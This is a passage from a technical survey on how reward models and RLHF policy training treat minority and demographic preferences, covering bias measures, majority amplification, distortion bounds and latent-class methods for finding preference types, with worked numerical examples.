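Some studies compare reward models with survey answers instead of choices between responses. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, with most of the data gathered in the third quarter of 2024. One source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from US opinion surveys with answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle had each reward model score every possible answer to a question, then converted the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The alignment measure compares these percentages with each group's actual answers and ranges from 0, when they are as different as possible, to 1, when they match.

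Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups. On PRISM, alignment with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But in OpinionQA, the groups ranked similarly by alignment from one model to the next, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and poorly with some religious groups and people with strong political views.

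This measure can rank reward models differently than group accuracy does. If a group splits 60/40 between two answers to a question, a reward model that gives both answers the same score has an alignment of 0.90. One that favors the less popular answer 55/45 has an alignment of 0.85, while one that favors the more popular answer 95/5 has 0.65. Nearly equal scores can therefore produce high alignment even if they put the answers in the wrong order. Doubling all of a model's scores would also change its alignment without changing any ordering, so differences in the scale of scores may explain why alignment varied so much between models.

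The consistent ranking of groups may have a similar explanation. If most of the models produce fairly even percentages, they will all align best with groups whose members are spread across the answers, and worst with groups whose members mostly agree. People with strong political views would then rank low even if no model had learned to disfavor them. Elle did not test this. Survey opinions also don't directly show which chatbot responses people prefer, since someone with a firm view may still like a balanced answer.

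In a related study, *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) controlled for this effect of spread. They asked 23 general language models to rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were and compared the predictions with real ratings from different groups. On a similar scale from 0 to 1, the models matched White annotators better than Black ones by an average of 0.089 before training to follow instructions and 0.047 afterward. The average difference between men and women was below 0.01. These models weren't trained as reward models, so the figures may not carry over to models that were.

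Both studies tried adding a description of the group to the prompt, which should help if hidden context is the only problem. Elle found that this had very little effect on reward models and lowered alignment more often than it raised it. Occhipinti and colleagues found that it moved the predictions of instruction-trained models closer to majority groups and further from minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness. A description of the group is evidently not enough if the model has not learned what that group prefers.

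### Scores for text about a group

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and similar language models to answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group would, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written from a US perspective scored −5.30 on average, and those from a Latin American and Caribbean perspective scored −6.10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means a 69% chance that someone would prefer the US answer. Answers written as non-religious people scored higher than those written as members of any religion, and answers written as non-binary people scored lower than those written as men or women.

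A chatbot trained on such scores may learn to express some viewpoints more than others. But the score differences don't measure whether the reward model predicts what Latin American or non-binary users prefer, because a language model wrote the answers, perhaps from stereotypes, and nobody from those groups rated them.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models on pairs of sentences in which one continuation fits a stereotype and the other contradicts it. One Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the stereotype higher in 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about professions, but in only 43% of those about race and 40% of those about religion. Because these opposite tendencies canceled out in the average, its overall rate of 51% looks neutral.

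Another test used sentences that differed only in their pronouns. ArmoRM scored the male version higher about as often as the female version, although it had the strongest tendency toward gender stereotypes of the five models studied most closely. The Skywork model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, but adding an explicit instruction to the prompt cut this to 61%. Models that did better on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but not about gender.

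The results show that a single bias score can be misleading, and a single accuracy figure for a group calls for the same caution. The results don't show whether preferences were erased, because the pairs are about women and men but neither group judged them. A reward model could avoid every stereotype and still rank answers to women's questions in an order that most women would reject.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some words for minority groups scored near the bottom. In one model, "homosexuals" scored about as low as fragments of computer code. The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in the rejected responses in training data meant to make chatbots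 harmless. The low scores could make a chatbot avoid mentioning these groups, and could reduce group accuracy if their members want answers that mention them. The word scores alone don't show whether either happens.

### Identical responses under different prompts

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues tested how a reward model's score for the same response changes with the user described in the prompt. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the user's race or gender, on topics such as cooking where the difference should not affect the answer. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and scored each response under both prompts in the pair, using the Skywork reward model that did well on RMGAP.

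| | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
| Share of responses with a higher score under the white or male prompt | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Mean difference, responses sampled from the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Mean difference, responses sampled from the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |

The apparent disadvantage for Black and female users, an average difference of about 0.24, does not change which response ranks first, because it adds the same amount to every response under a prompt.

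The difference in the last two rows does affect ranking, because responses gain more from the white prompt if the chatbot originally wrote them for a white user. Demir and colleagues isolate an "own-prompt bonus" of about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, which a response receives under the prompt it was written for. If a response written for a man and one written for a woman would otherwise tie, the reward model gives the first a 54% chance of being preferred under the male prompt and 46% under the female prompt.

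This shows that the reward model uses the cue in the prompt, which a model must do to serve groups with different preferences. The experiment has no human choices, so it can't show whether the model uses the cue correctly. The bonus encourages needless differences if women and men want the same cooking instructions, but would improve accuracy for both if they want different ones and the bonus is in the right direction.

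### A repair that equalizes scores

Li and colleagues also propose a repair called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It takes pairs of answers written from the perspectives of different groups, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and fine-tunes the reward model to score them equally. The training loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,a_1)-r(x,a_2))^2\big] + \lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_0$ is the reward model's original parameters and the second term keeps the new parameters $\theta$ close to them. At $\lambda = 1$ the model doesn't change, and at $\lambda = 0$ it could minimize the loss by giving every response the same score.

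They tested the method on two models. The average gap in agreement between groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for the smaller model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the larger. Accuracy in RewardBench's four categories fell by 3 to 6 points for the smaller model and by 5 to 11 for the larger.

The gap between groups can shrink without agreement improving for any of them. If fine-tuning only made the scores noisier and moved every group's agreement 40% of the way toward 50%, the gaps would shrink by 40%, close to what Li and colleagues found. But they report that agreement improved for groups that had been poorly served, so added noise can't be the whole explanation.

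Equal scores are also a questionable target. Suppose religious and non-religious users each prefer the answer that reflects their own outlook. A reward model that scores the two answers equally predicts no preference for either group, so it erases both preferences, whereas the original model erased only one. That may be reasonable on controversial questions, where developers may not want a chatbot to take sides. But it changes the scores without fixing the underlying problem, which is that the model has no information about who is judging.

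### What demographic labels miss

Demographic groups do differ on average. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. (The figures come from a regression on five-point ratings, so they probably refer to odds and not to the ratings themselves.)

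The researchers then trained chatbots on the ratings of one group at a time, without a reward model. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Using liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and using White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6. Each group's feedback therefore contains a pattern that a model can learn. The study did not measure how accurately any model predicts a group's choices, so it does not show that training on everyone's ratings erases these patterns.

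But people within each group also disagreed substantially. Agreement on toxicity ratings ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.38 among women and among men. A model given only a person's group would miss much of what distinguishes that person's ratings.

Raj's study of PRISM suggests the same. It fitted a separate line for each of 1,394 people to predict that person's ratings from the reward model's scores. This reduced the typical prediction error by 8.6% compared with using one line for everyone. Of six demographic characteristics, only gender had an effect that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in how high people's ratings were overall. However, these lines mainly capture how people use a rating scale, so they could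 miss the unusual tastes of someone with ordinary rating habits. A line reverses the reward model's ranking of two responses only if it slopes downward, which happened for one person.

Occhipinti and colleagues cite more direct evidence from earlier studies, in which a person's past judgments or stated values predicted their new judgments better than demographic labels did.

When demographic groups overlap this much in their preferences, comparing their accuracies can hide most of the erasure. Suppose 20% of the people in one age group and 30% in another prefer short answers, everyone follows their preference 90% of the time, and the reward model always favors the longer answer. Its accuracy is 74% for the first group and 66% for the second, an 8-point gap similar to those in PRISM. If the same share of each group preferred short answers, the gap would disappear. In both cases, though, the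 model is right 90% of the time for people who prefer long answers and 10% of the time for people who prefer short ones. Developers would find this 80-point gap only if they grouped people by their past choices.

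## How policy training enlarges the majority's advantage

Users see only the responses of the policy, the chatbot that developers train to earn high scores from the reward model. This training can make the chatbot give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when the majority among the judges is modest. The policy $\pi$ is trained to maximize the objective given earlier, $\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with $\beta$ now in place of $\tau$. The KL divergence is zero when the policy gives every response the same probability as the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. Without this penalty, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors.

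### Two responses and a 60/40 split

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what the best policy does when people disagree about two responses. At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one response to another gains nothing, so $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ must be the same for every response. That gives

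$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If a share $p$ of people prefers response A to response B, an accurate Bradley–Terry reward model leaves a score gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The policy's odds are then

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $p = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the odds among people are 1.5 to 1, but the policy's odds are $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ to 1, so it gives A about 98.3% of the time. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of $\beta$ at 0.01 to 0.1.

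| Share of people preferring A | Policy gives A, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

These figures depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a developer who rescales the scores before policy training will get different results at the same $\beta$. The formula also describes a fully trained policy, and developers may stop training sooner. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that early stopping can reduce the effect but doesn't change the lopsided training target.

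As with the 80/20 vote, the harm depends on whether everyone shares the same mild preference or a minority consistently disagrees. If 40% of people always want B, they get it 1.7% of the time.

### What a more accurate reward model can change

Xiao and colleagues stress that the imbalance remains even when the reward model is an "oracle" that fully represents human preferences. In the 60/40 case, the reward model represents the minority's preferences perfectly, but the policy still almost never produces the response the minority prefers. More capacity can't help because the reward model already has no error.

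The outcome is different when the prompt reveals the group. In the length example, a 10% minority begins its prompts with "Quick question" and picks the shorter answer 80% of the time. The table shows what a policy would do on those prompts if it were initially equally likely to give a long or short answer. The middle rows come from the models with weight penalties of 0.03 and 0.02.

| Reward model, minority's prompts | Predicted probability of "longer" | Policy gives longer answer, $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
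|---|---|---|---|
| Too small to use the cue | 0.74 | 99.997% | over 99.9999% |
| Penalty just above the threshold | 0.52 | 69% | 99.97% |
| Penalty just below the threshold | 0.47 | 23% | 0.0006% |
| Uses the cue fully | 0.20 | 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

The small reward model has learned one answer for everyone, and the policy gives that answer almost every time on prompts where most of the writers want the other one. With the larger reward model, policy training favors the minority, who get short answers nearly every time. Added capacity therefore makes more difference after policy training than before it, provided that it moves the prediction across 50%.

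The middle rows show that policy training restores a flattened preference if the reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but worsens the error if the ranking is slightly wrong. When $\beta$ is small, a tiny change in the reward model can change which answer a whole group receives. Group accuracy is poor at detecting flattening, but it is a better guide here than log loss.

The policy also needs enough capacity to detect "Quick question", or it will give everyone the same kind of answer however good the scores are. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem for tasks where each answer is either valid or invalid. If the policy can't represent the ideal spread of valid answers, a small $\beta$ pushes it towards a few of them, because any gain in the share of valid answers eventually outweighs staying close to the starting model. This prediction is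 qualitative and concerns valid answers rather than conflicting tastes.

### Rewarding variety separately

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. It can be split into

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The cross-entropy $H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is high when the policy writes things the starting model would find improbable. The entropy $H(\pi)$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight:

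$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The population's odds now have exponent $1/\alpha$, and the starting model's odds have exponent $\beta/\alpha$. If $\alpha = 1$ and the starting model is evenly split, a 60/40 split among people produces a 60/40 split in the policy.

Raising $\beta$ to 1 in the ordinary objective also gives 60/40 from an even start, but it keeps the policy close to the starting model. If that model already favors A by 9 to 1, the trained policy gives A 93% of the time, compared with 65% when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

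Slocum and colleagues tested a version of Soft Preference Learning modeled on direct preference optimization. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and compared the method with the usual way of adding variety, raising the temperature, which makes each choice of token more random. Soft Preference Learning had the better tradeoff between quality and diversity in all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. Raising the temperature soon produced gibberish, while the output of Soft Preference Learning degraded more slowly.

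Variety also helped with hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts. On the hardest grade-school problems, the new method needed 84 attempts to do as well as the ordinary method did with 128. Ordinary training did better on the easier problems. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge, the new method improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

These results don't establish that minorities were better served. The diversity measures compare responses with each other without using any group's judgments, and a varied set of answers may still leave out the one a minority wants. Quality also fell at high $\alpha$, and the best settings lay between ordinary training and full proportionality at $\alpha = 1$. Slocum and colleagues suspect that quality fell partly because labels are noisy, since favoring the majority filters out mistakes much as a majority vote does. At $\alpha =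 0.2$, twice the ordinary value in these experiments, a 60/40 split would still become 88/12.

Xiao and colleagues had earlier derived the term that makes a policy match the reward model's preferences. It is a similar entropy term, with no pull towards the starting model. For practical use, they restricted it to responses that resemble natural language. This version lowered the divergence between policy and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. But a policy that matched the reward model perfectly would also repeat its mistakes. With the small reward model in the length example, it would give long answers to the minority 74% of the time.

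Both groups of researchers blame the KL penalty, but this seems to me an odd way to describe the formula.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure toward collapse, while the penalty only opposes it. The formula supports this, since without a penalty the policy would always give the top-scoring response, even after a 51/49 vote. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that adding it preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. The problem with the usual penalty is that it is weak, and strengthening it also makes the policy copy the starting model's biases.

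A proportional policy gives people their preferred response less often, on average, than one that favors the majority. Suppose 60% of people always want A and 40% always want B. Moving the policy from 98.3% A to 60% A raises the minority's chance of getting its preferred response from 1.7% to 40%, but lowers the majority's from 98.3% to 60%. The average chance across everyone falls from 60% to 52%.

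### Distortion and average satisfaction

Gölz and colleagues judge alignment methods by average satisfaction. They assume that each person has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa(u(a)-u(b))\big)$. A larger $\kappa$ means that choices follow utilities more reliably. (The paper writes $\kappa$ as $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the worst-case value, over all populations, of

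$$\frac{\text{highest average utility of any allowed policy}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

with unlimited comparisons. In the version with a KL limit, the allowed policies are those within a fixed divergence of the starting model. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility they might have had.

The bounds use the quantity

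$$D = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

If a person would pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is about 2.34.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least $D$ | at least $D$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $D$ | $D$ |
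| RLHF and direct preference optimization | above $D$, at most $D^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ |

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not use scores. It seeks a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, averaged over people. All these bounds assume that each response's score can be set independently and that the policy can represent any distribution, so none of the loss comes from a model that is too small.

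Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 19% of people assign a utility of 1 to response $a$ and 0 to every other response, while the rest assign 0 to $a$ and 0.1 to every other response. At $\kappa = 4.6$, the minority picks $a$ 99% of the time and the majority picks the other response 61% of the time. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50/50 because the minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split. No method can then tell $a$ from the other responses, although its average utility is 2.3 times theirs.

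RLHF can do much worse when a KL limit applies, and it can harm the majority instead of the minority. In a construction from Gölz and colleagues, most people love response $c$, mildly like $a$ and get nothing from $b$, while a tiny minority cares only about $b$. Most of the comparisons involve $c$, but the starting model almost never writes it, so the policy has to choose between $a$ and $b$. With a 4% minority and $\kappa = 4.6$, $b$ beats $c$ 4.9% of the time and $a$ beats $c$ 4.6% of the time. The reward model therefore scores $b$ higher, and the policy favors it, although $a$ has five times the average utility. RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

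*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, makes this result less alarming by showing that the exponential growth comes from a mismatch between the responses people compare and those the starting model writes. Without the mismatch, RLHF with clipped rewards has a distortion proportional to $\kappa$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers can avoid the mismatch by collecting comparisons of the starting model's own responses, but reusing a public dataset of other models' responses may introduce it.

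### When the average hides a group

Low distortion does not protect a minority. If 80% of people get a utility of 1 from $a$ and nothing from $b$, and 20% the reverse, a policy that always gives $a$ has the highest average utility of any policy that treats everyone alike. Its distortion is therefore 1, even though the minority gets nothing. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility "necessary, but not sufficient". The alignment gap in MaxMin-RLHF, by contrast, measures the loss to one group.

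Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group's average utility with what the best single policy for that group would give it. Their method, GLHF, uses each user's known group memberships and can give different users different mixes of responses. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most $D$, even when groups overlap. If a group's members share a favorite response and the KL limit allows the policy to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

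They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The table shows the highest distortion among six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. It also includes a second test, which used a language model's ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

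| Policy | Worst-group distortion, coffees | Worst-group distortion, answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group membership | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Choosing a coffee at random served the worst-off group better than either method that learned one policy for everyone. Those methods raised average utility over the whole population but lowered it for several groups. Random choice did badly when the choice was among answers, partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

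The first two rows use the same learning procedure, so the difference between them comes from knowing who the user is. The policies only chose from a short list, whereas a chatbot would also have to learn how preferences carry over from one prompt to another. The guarantee covers groups that developers name before training, so people who share a taste but no recorded characteristic get no guarantee of their own.

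## Latent-class models and the number of preference types

Developers can use a latent-class model to look for groups they can't name in advance because the members have only a taste in common. The model assumes that the population consists of $K$ types and that everyone of the same type shares one reward function. The data don't label the types, so training has to infer them from each person's comparisons. This usually requires knowing which comparisons came from the same person.

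The method comes from choice modelling, a branch of economics and marketing that predicts which option people will pick. Marketing researchers have used it since the late 1980s to find groups of shoppers with different tastes in brands. *Preference-based Segments from Mixed Logit, Latent Class, and Latent Class Mixed Logit* (Campos-Requena and Vásquez-Lavin, 2025) describes latent class logit as one of the most popular techniques for this purpose. "Logit" refers to the logistic choice rule, which the Bradley–Terry model also uses.

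### One type per person

Let type $k$ have share $\eta_k$ and reward function $r_k$. If person $i$ chose response $y^+_{ij}$ over $y^-_{ij}$ in comparison $j$, the probability of all that person's choices is

$$P_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k \prod_j \sigma\big(r_k(x_{ij},y^+_{ij}) - r_k(x_{ij},y^-_{ij})\big)$$

The product is inside the sum because a person keeps the same type across comparisons. This lets the model distinguish consistent dissent from occasional lapses.

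Take the length example without the phrase "Quick question". The 90% majority picks the longer answer 80% of the time, and the 10% minority picks the shorter one 80% of the time. Suppose someone picks the shorter answer in four of five comparisons. That sequence has a probability of $0.8^4 \times 0.2 = 0.082$ for a member of the minority and $0.2^4 \times 0.8 = 0.0013$ for a member of the majority. Taking the groups' shares into account, the probability that this person belongs to the minority is

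$$\frac{0.1\times 0.082}{0.1\times 0.082 + 0.9\times 0.0013} = 88\%$$

After a single choice of the shorter answer, it would be only 31%.

### Expectation–maximization

Fitting the reward functions would be easy if we knew everyone's type, and finding everyone's type would be easy if we knew the reward functions. Expectation–maximization (EM) alternates between the two. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues use a version with "hard" assignment, in which each person belongs entirely to one type at a time:

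1. Start with $K$ different reward models.
2. For each person, multiply together the probabilities that a reward model gives to their choices. Assign the person to the model with the highest product. This is the expectation step.
3. Train each reward model with the ordinary log loss on the comparisons of the people assigned to it. This is the maximization step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

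We can run the algorithm by hand on the length example, with $K=2$ and five comparisons per person. Suppose one model starts by giving the longer answer a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The expectation step assigns everyone who picked the longer answer at least three times to the first model and everyone else to the second. Training then moves the two predictions to 0.82 and 0.25. On the next pass nobody changes model, so the algorithm stops. The minority now has a reward model that ranks the shorter answer first.

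The result is inexact because hard assignment ignores the types' shares and any doubt about where a person belongs. Someone who picked the shorter answer three times out of five goes to the short-answer type, although the probability that they belong there is only 31%. That type ends up with 15% of the population, and more than a third of its members prefer long answers. Soft assignment avoids this error by dividing each person's comparisons between the types according to the probability that the person belongs to each.

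The result also depends on where the models start. If their initial predictions are 0.9 and 0.7, the algorithm assigns the first model only the people who picked the longer answer all five times, and training moves its prediction to 1. The second model is assigned everyone else, and its prediction moves to 0.63. The algorithm then stops with both models ranking the longer answer first, which erases the minority's preference even though two types were enough to represent it.

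### MaxMin-RLHF's clustering test

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on 60 training users simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each of two groups. They set $K=2$ and trained two reward models built on Tulu2-7B. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had assigned every user to the correct group. They report similar results on all three datasets, each with a different pair of groups.

This clustering test was about as easy as possible because the groups were the same size and the algorithm was told how many there were. Every simulated user in a group followed the same written instruction, so the types were certain to exist. The researchers varied the ratio between the groups when they trained a single reward model, but they report the clustering test only for an even split. At a ratio of 10:1, the 60 users would have included only five or six from the minority.

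The number of comparisons per person also matters. In the length example, even someone who knew both types' exact probabilities would have only a 3% chance of classifying all 60 people correctly from five comparisons each, but a 98% chance from 25 each.

Real people of the same type also differ from one another. *Latent class analysis was accurate but sensitive in data simulations* varied the size of these differences among 588 simulated people. Latent class analysis put everyone in the right class when people within a class were very similar, but only 73% to 75% of them when they varied more.

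### The number of types as capacity

A latent-class model with one type is an ordinary reward model, and each additional type adds another reward function. The number of types, $K$, is therefore a form of capacity. If $K$ is too small, the model has to merge some types, and training on average loss determines which ones.

Suppose 50% of people want long, serious answers, 40% want short, serious ones and 10% want short, funny ones. Half of the pairs differ only in length and half only in humor. Everyone follows their own taste 80% of the time and makes enough comparisons to reveal their type. A model with $K=2$ has three ways to merge them:

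| Types that share a reward function | Increase in mean log loss |
|---|---|
| Short and serious, short and funny | 0.032 |
| Long and serious, short and funny | 0.066 |
| Long and serious, short and serious | 0.086 |

A model with two types fits the data best by merging the rare type with the common type it most resembles. The merged type gives the funnier answer a 0.32 probability of being preferred, so the model's accuracy for the rare type is 80% on length and 20% on humor. Adding a third type would raise accuracy on humor to 80%.

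Increasing the number of types $K$ from two to three is a fairly clean test of capacity, because the model gains capacity but uses the same information. If accuracy for a rare type improves, the two-type model was too small. Increasing $K$ from one to two does not isolate capacity, because the model also starts to use information about which comparisons came from the same person.

### How often statistical criteria miss a small class

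Statisticians have long had to choose $K$ without knowing the true number of types. They often do so by fitting the model with several values of $K$ and picking the one with the lowest value of

$$-2\log L + A\,p$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data and $p$ is the number of parameters. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) sets $A=2$. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets $A=\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of people, so it penalizes extra types more heavily in all but the smallest samples.

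Suppose each type has ten weights, so that adding a type adds 11 parameters, the ten weights and the type's share of the population. With 1,000 people, the new type has to raise the log-likelihood by 11 to pass AIC and by 38 to pass BIC. If separating a small type from a larger one raises the log-likelihood by 2 per member, the small type needs at least six members to pass AIC and at least 19 to pass BIC.

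Dziak, Coffman and colleagues, in *Sensitivity and Specificity of Information Criteria*, measured how often such criteria fail. An earlier analysis of six kinds of delinquent behavior among adolescents had found four classes, with 49%, 26%, 18% and 6% of the population. Treating these classes as the truth, they generated 1,000 datasets at each of several sample sizes. With 1,400 people, BIC picked too few classes more than half the time, although the smallest class would have had over 80 members, while AIC usually picked the correct number. When they merged the two smallest classes into one of 24.5%, BIC needed far fewer people to find all three.

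A small class is also easier to miss when it resembles a larger one. Oliveira-Brochado and Martins (2014), in *Identifying Small Market Segments with Mixture Regression Models*, simulated 300 consumers with ten observations each. Two segments were large and clearly different, and a third, with 5% to 10% of the consumers, differed from one of them by varying amounts. The table shows how often two criteria underestimated or overestimated the number of segments.

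| Difference between the small segment and its neighbor | BIC, too few | BIC, too many | AIC, too few | AIC, too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 18% | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| Medium | 34% | 5% | 3% | 45% |
| Small | 74% | 8% | 18% | 48% |

Without the small segment, BIC chose the correct number of segments every time. Each observation in this simulation was a number on a continuous scale, which generally contains more information than a choice between two responses, so small preference types may be even harder to find from such choices.

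According to *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) tends to underestimate the number of classes in samples of fewer than 300 people. *Is adding more indicators to a latent class analysis beneficial or detrimental?* cites a study of a related clustering method in which fit indices, including BIC, gave the right number only 42% of the time with 1,000 people. Brochado and Martins compared 26 criteria under a wider range of conditions and found that how well each one performed depended on the conditions.

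Oliveira-Brochado and Martins would rather underestimate the number of segments than overestimate it, partly because it makes more sense to a manager to treat a small segment as part of its larger neighbor. That may be reasonable for selling products, but in a reward model, merging the segments erases the minority's preference.

Developers can't apply these criteria to large reward models by counting parameters. One low-rank adapter of the size described earlier has 131,072 parameters. If each type needed its own adapter, a second type would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 450,000 for BIC to favor it with 1,000 people. But if those people made 100 comparisons each, guessing 50/50 on everything would give a log-likelihood of about −69,000. The maximum is zero, so a second type could raise it by at most about 69,000. BIC and AIC would therefore both select a single type whatever people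 preferred. Developers instead have to choose the number of types by how well the model predicts held-out comparisons.

### What two-way and three-way choices can identify

Choosing $K$ well doesn't identify the types if different sets of types fit the data equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis) shows that this can happen when each person compares only one pair of responses. The proof uses a population in which half the people have reward weights $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$. Every pair then splits 50/50, whatever $\beta$ is, so it is impossible to tell from the comparisons how strong the two groups' preferences are.

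The problem isn't limited to equal groups. Recall the reviews that the majority scores 0, 2 and 4 for short, medium and long, while the minority scores them 4, 2 and 0. Compare two populations:

- In the opposed population, 80% have the majority's scores and 20% have the minority's.
- In the indifferent population, 60% have the majority's scores and 40% don't care about length at all.

If a member of the majority picks the longer of two reviews with probability $q$, the opposed population picks it with probability $0.8q + 0.2(1-q)$ and the indifferent population with probability $0.6q + 0.4\times 0.5$. Both equal $0.2 + 0.6q$, so the populations match on every possible pair. They don't match when people choose their favorite of all three reviews:

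| Choice | Opposed population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Long over medium | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Medium over short | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Long over short | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| Long as favorite of three | 69.7% | 65.3% |
| Medium as favorite of three | 11.7% | 20.4% |
| Short as favorite of three | 18.6% | 14.3% |

People who strongly prefer short or long reviews rarely pick the medium one, but people with no preference pick it a third of the time. A model trained only on pairwise comparisons could misclassify a minority that wants short reviews as a larger group with no preference.

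This is consistent with the earlier result that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups is identifiable in all but a vanishingly small set of cases, because exactly opposed groups are among the exceptions. Real groups are rarely exact opposites, but if they are close to it, telling the two explanations apart may take an impractical amount of data.

For choices among three or more responses, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 econometrics theorem that one choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of reward weights, given infinitely many people. The theorem assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that those features vary enough, and that extreme weights are not too common. It also assumes that people's preferences are independent of the prompts and responses they see, which can fail in datasets such as PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts.

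As with the 80/20 vote, asking each person more than once can resolve the ambiguity. According to the paper's abstract, binary comparisons are insufficient with any finite amount of data per user, but the proof covers only one comparison each. The broader claim is too pessimistic if there are only a few types. It makes more sense if everyone may have different weights, because a model with many features would then need a very large number of comparisons from each person.

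### EM-DPO

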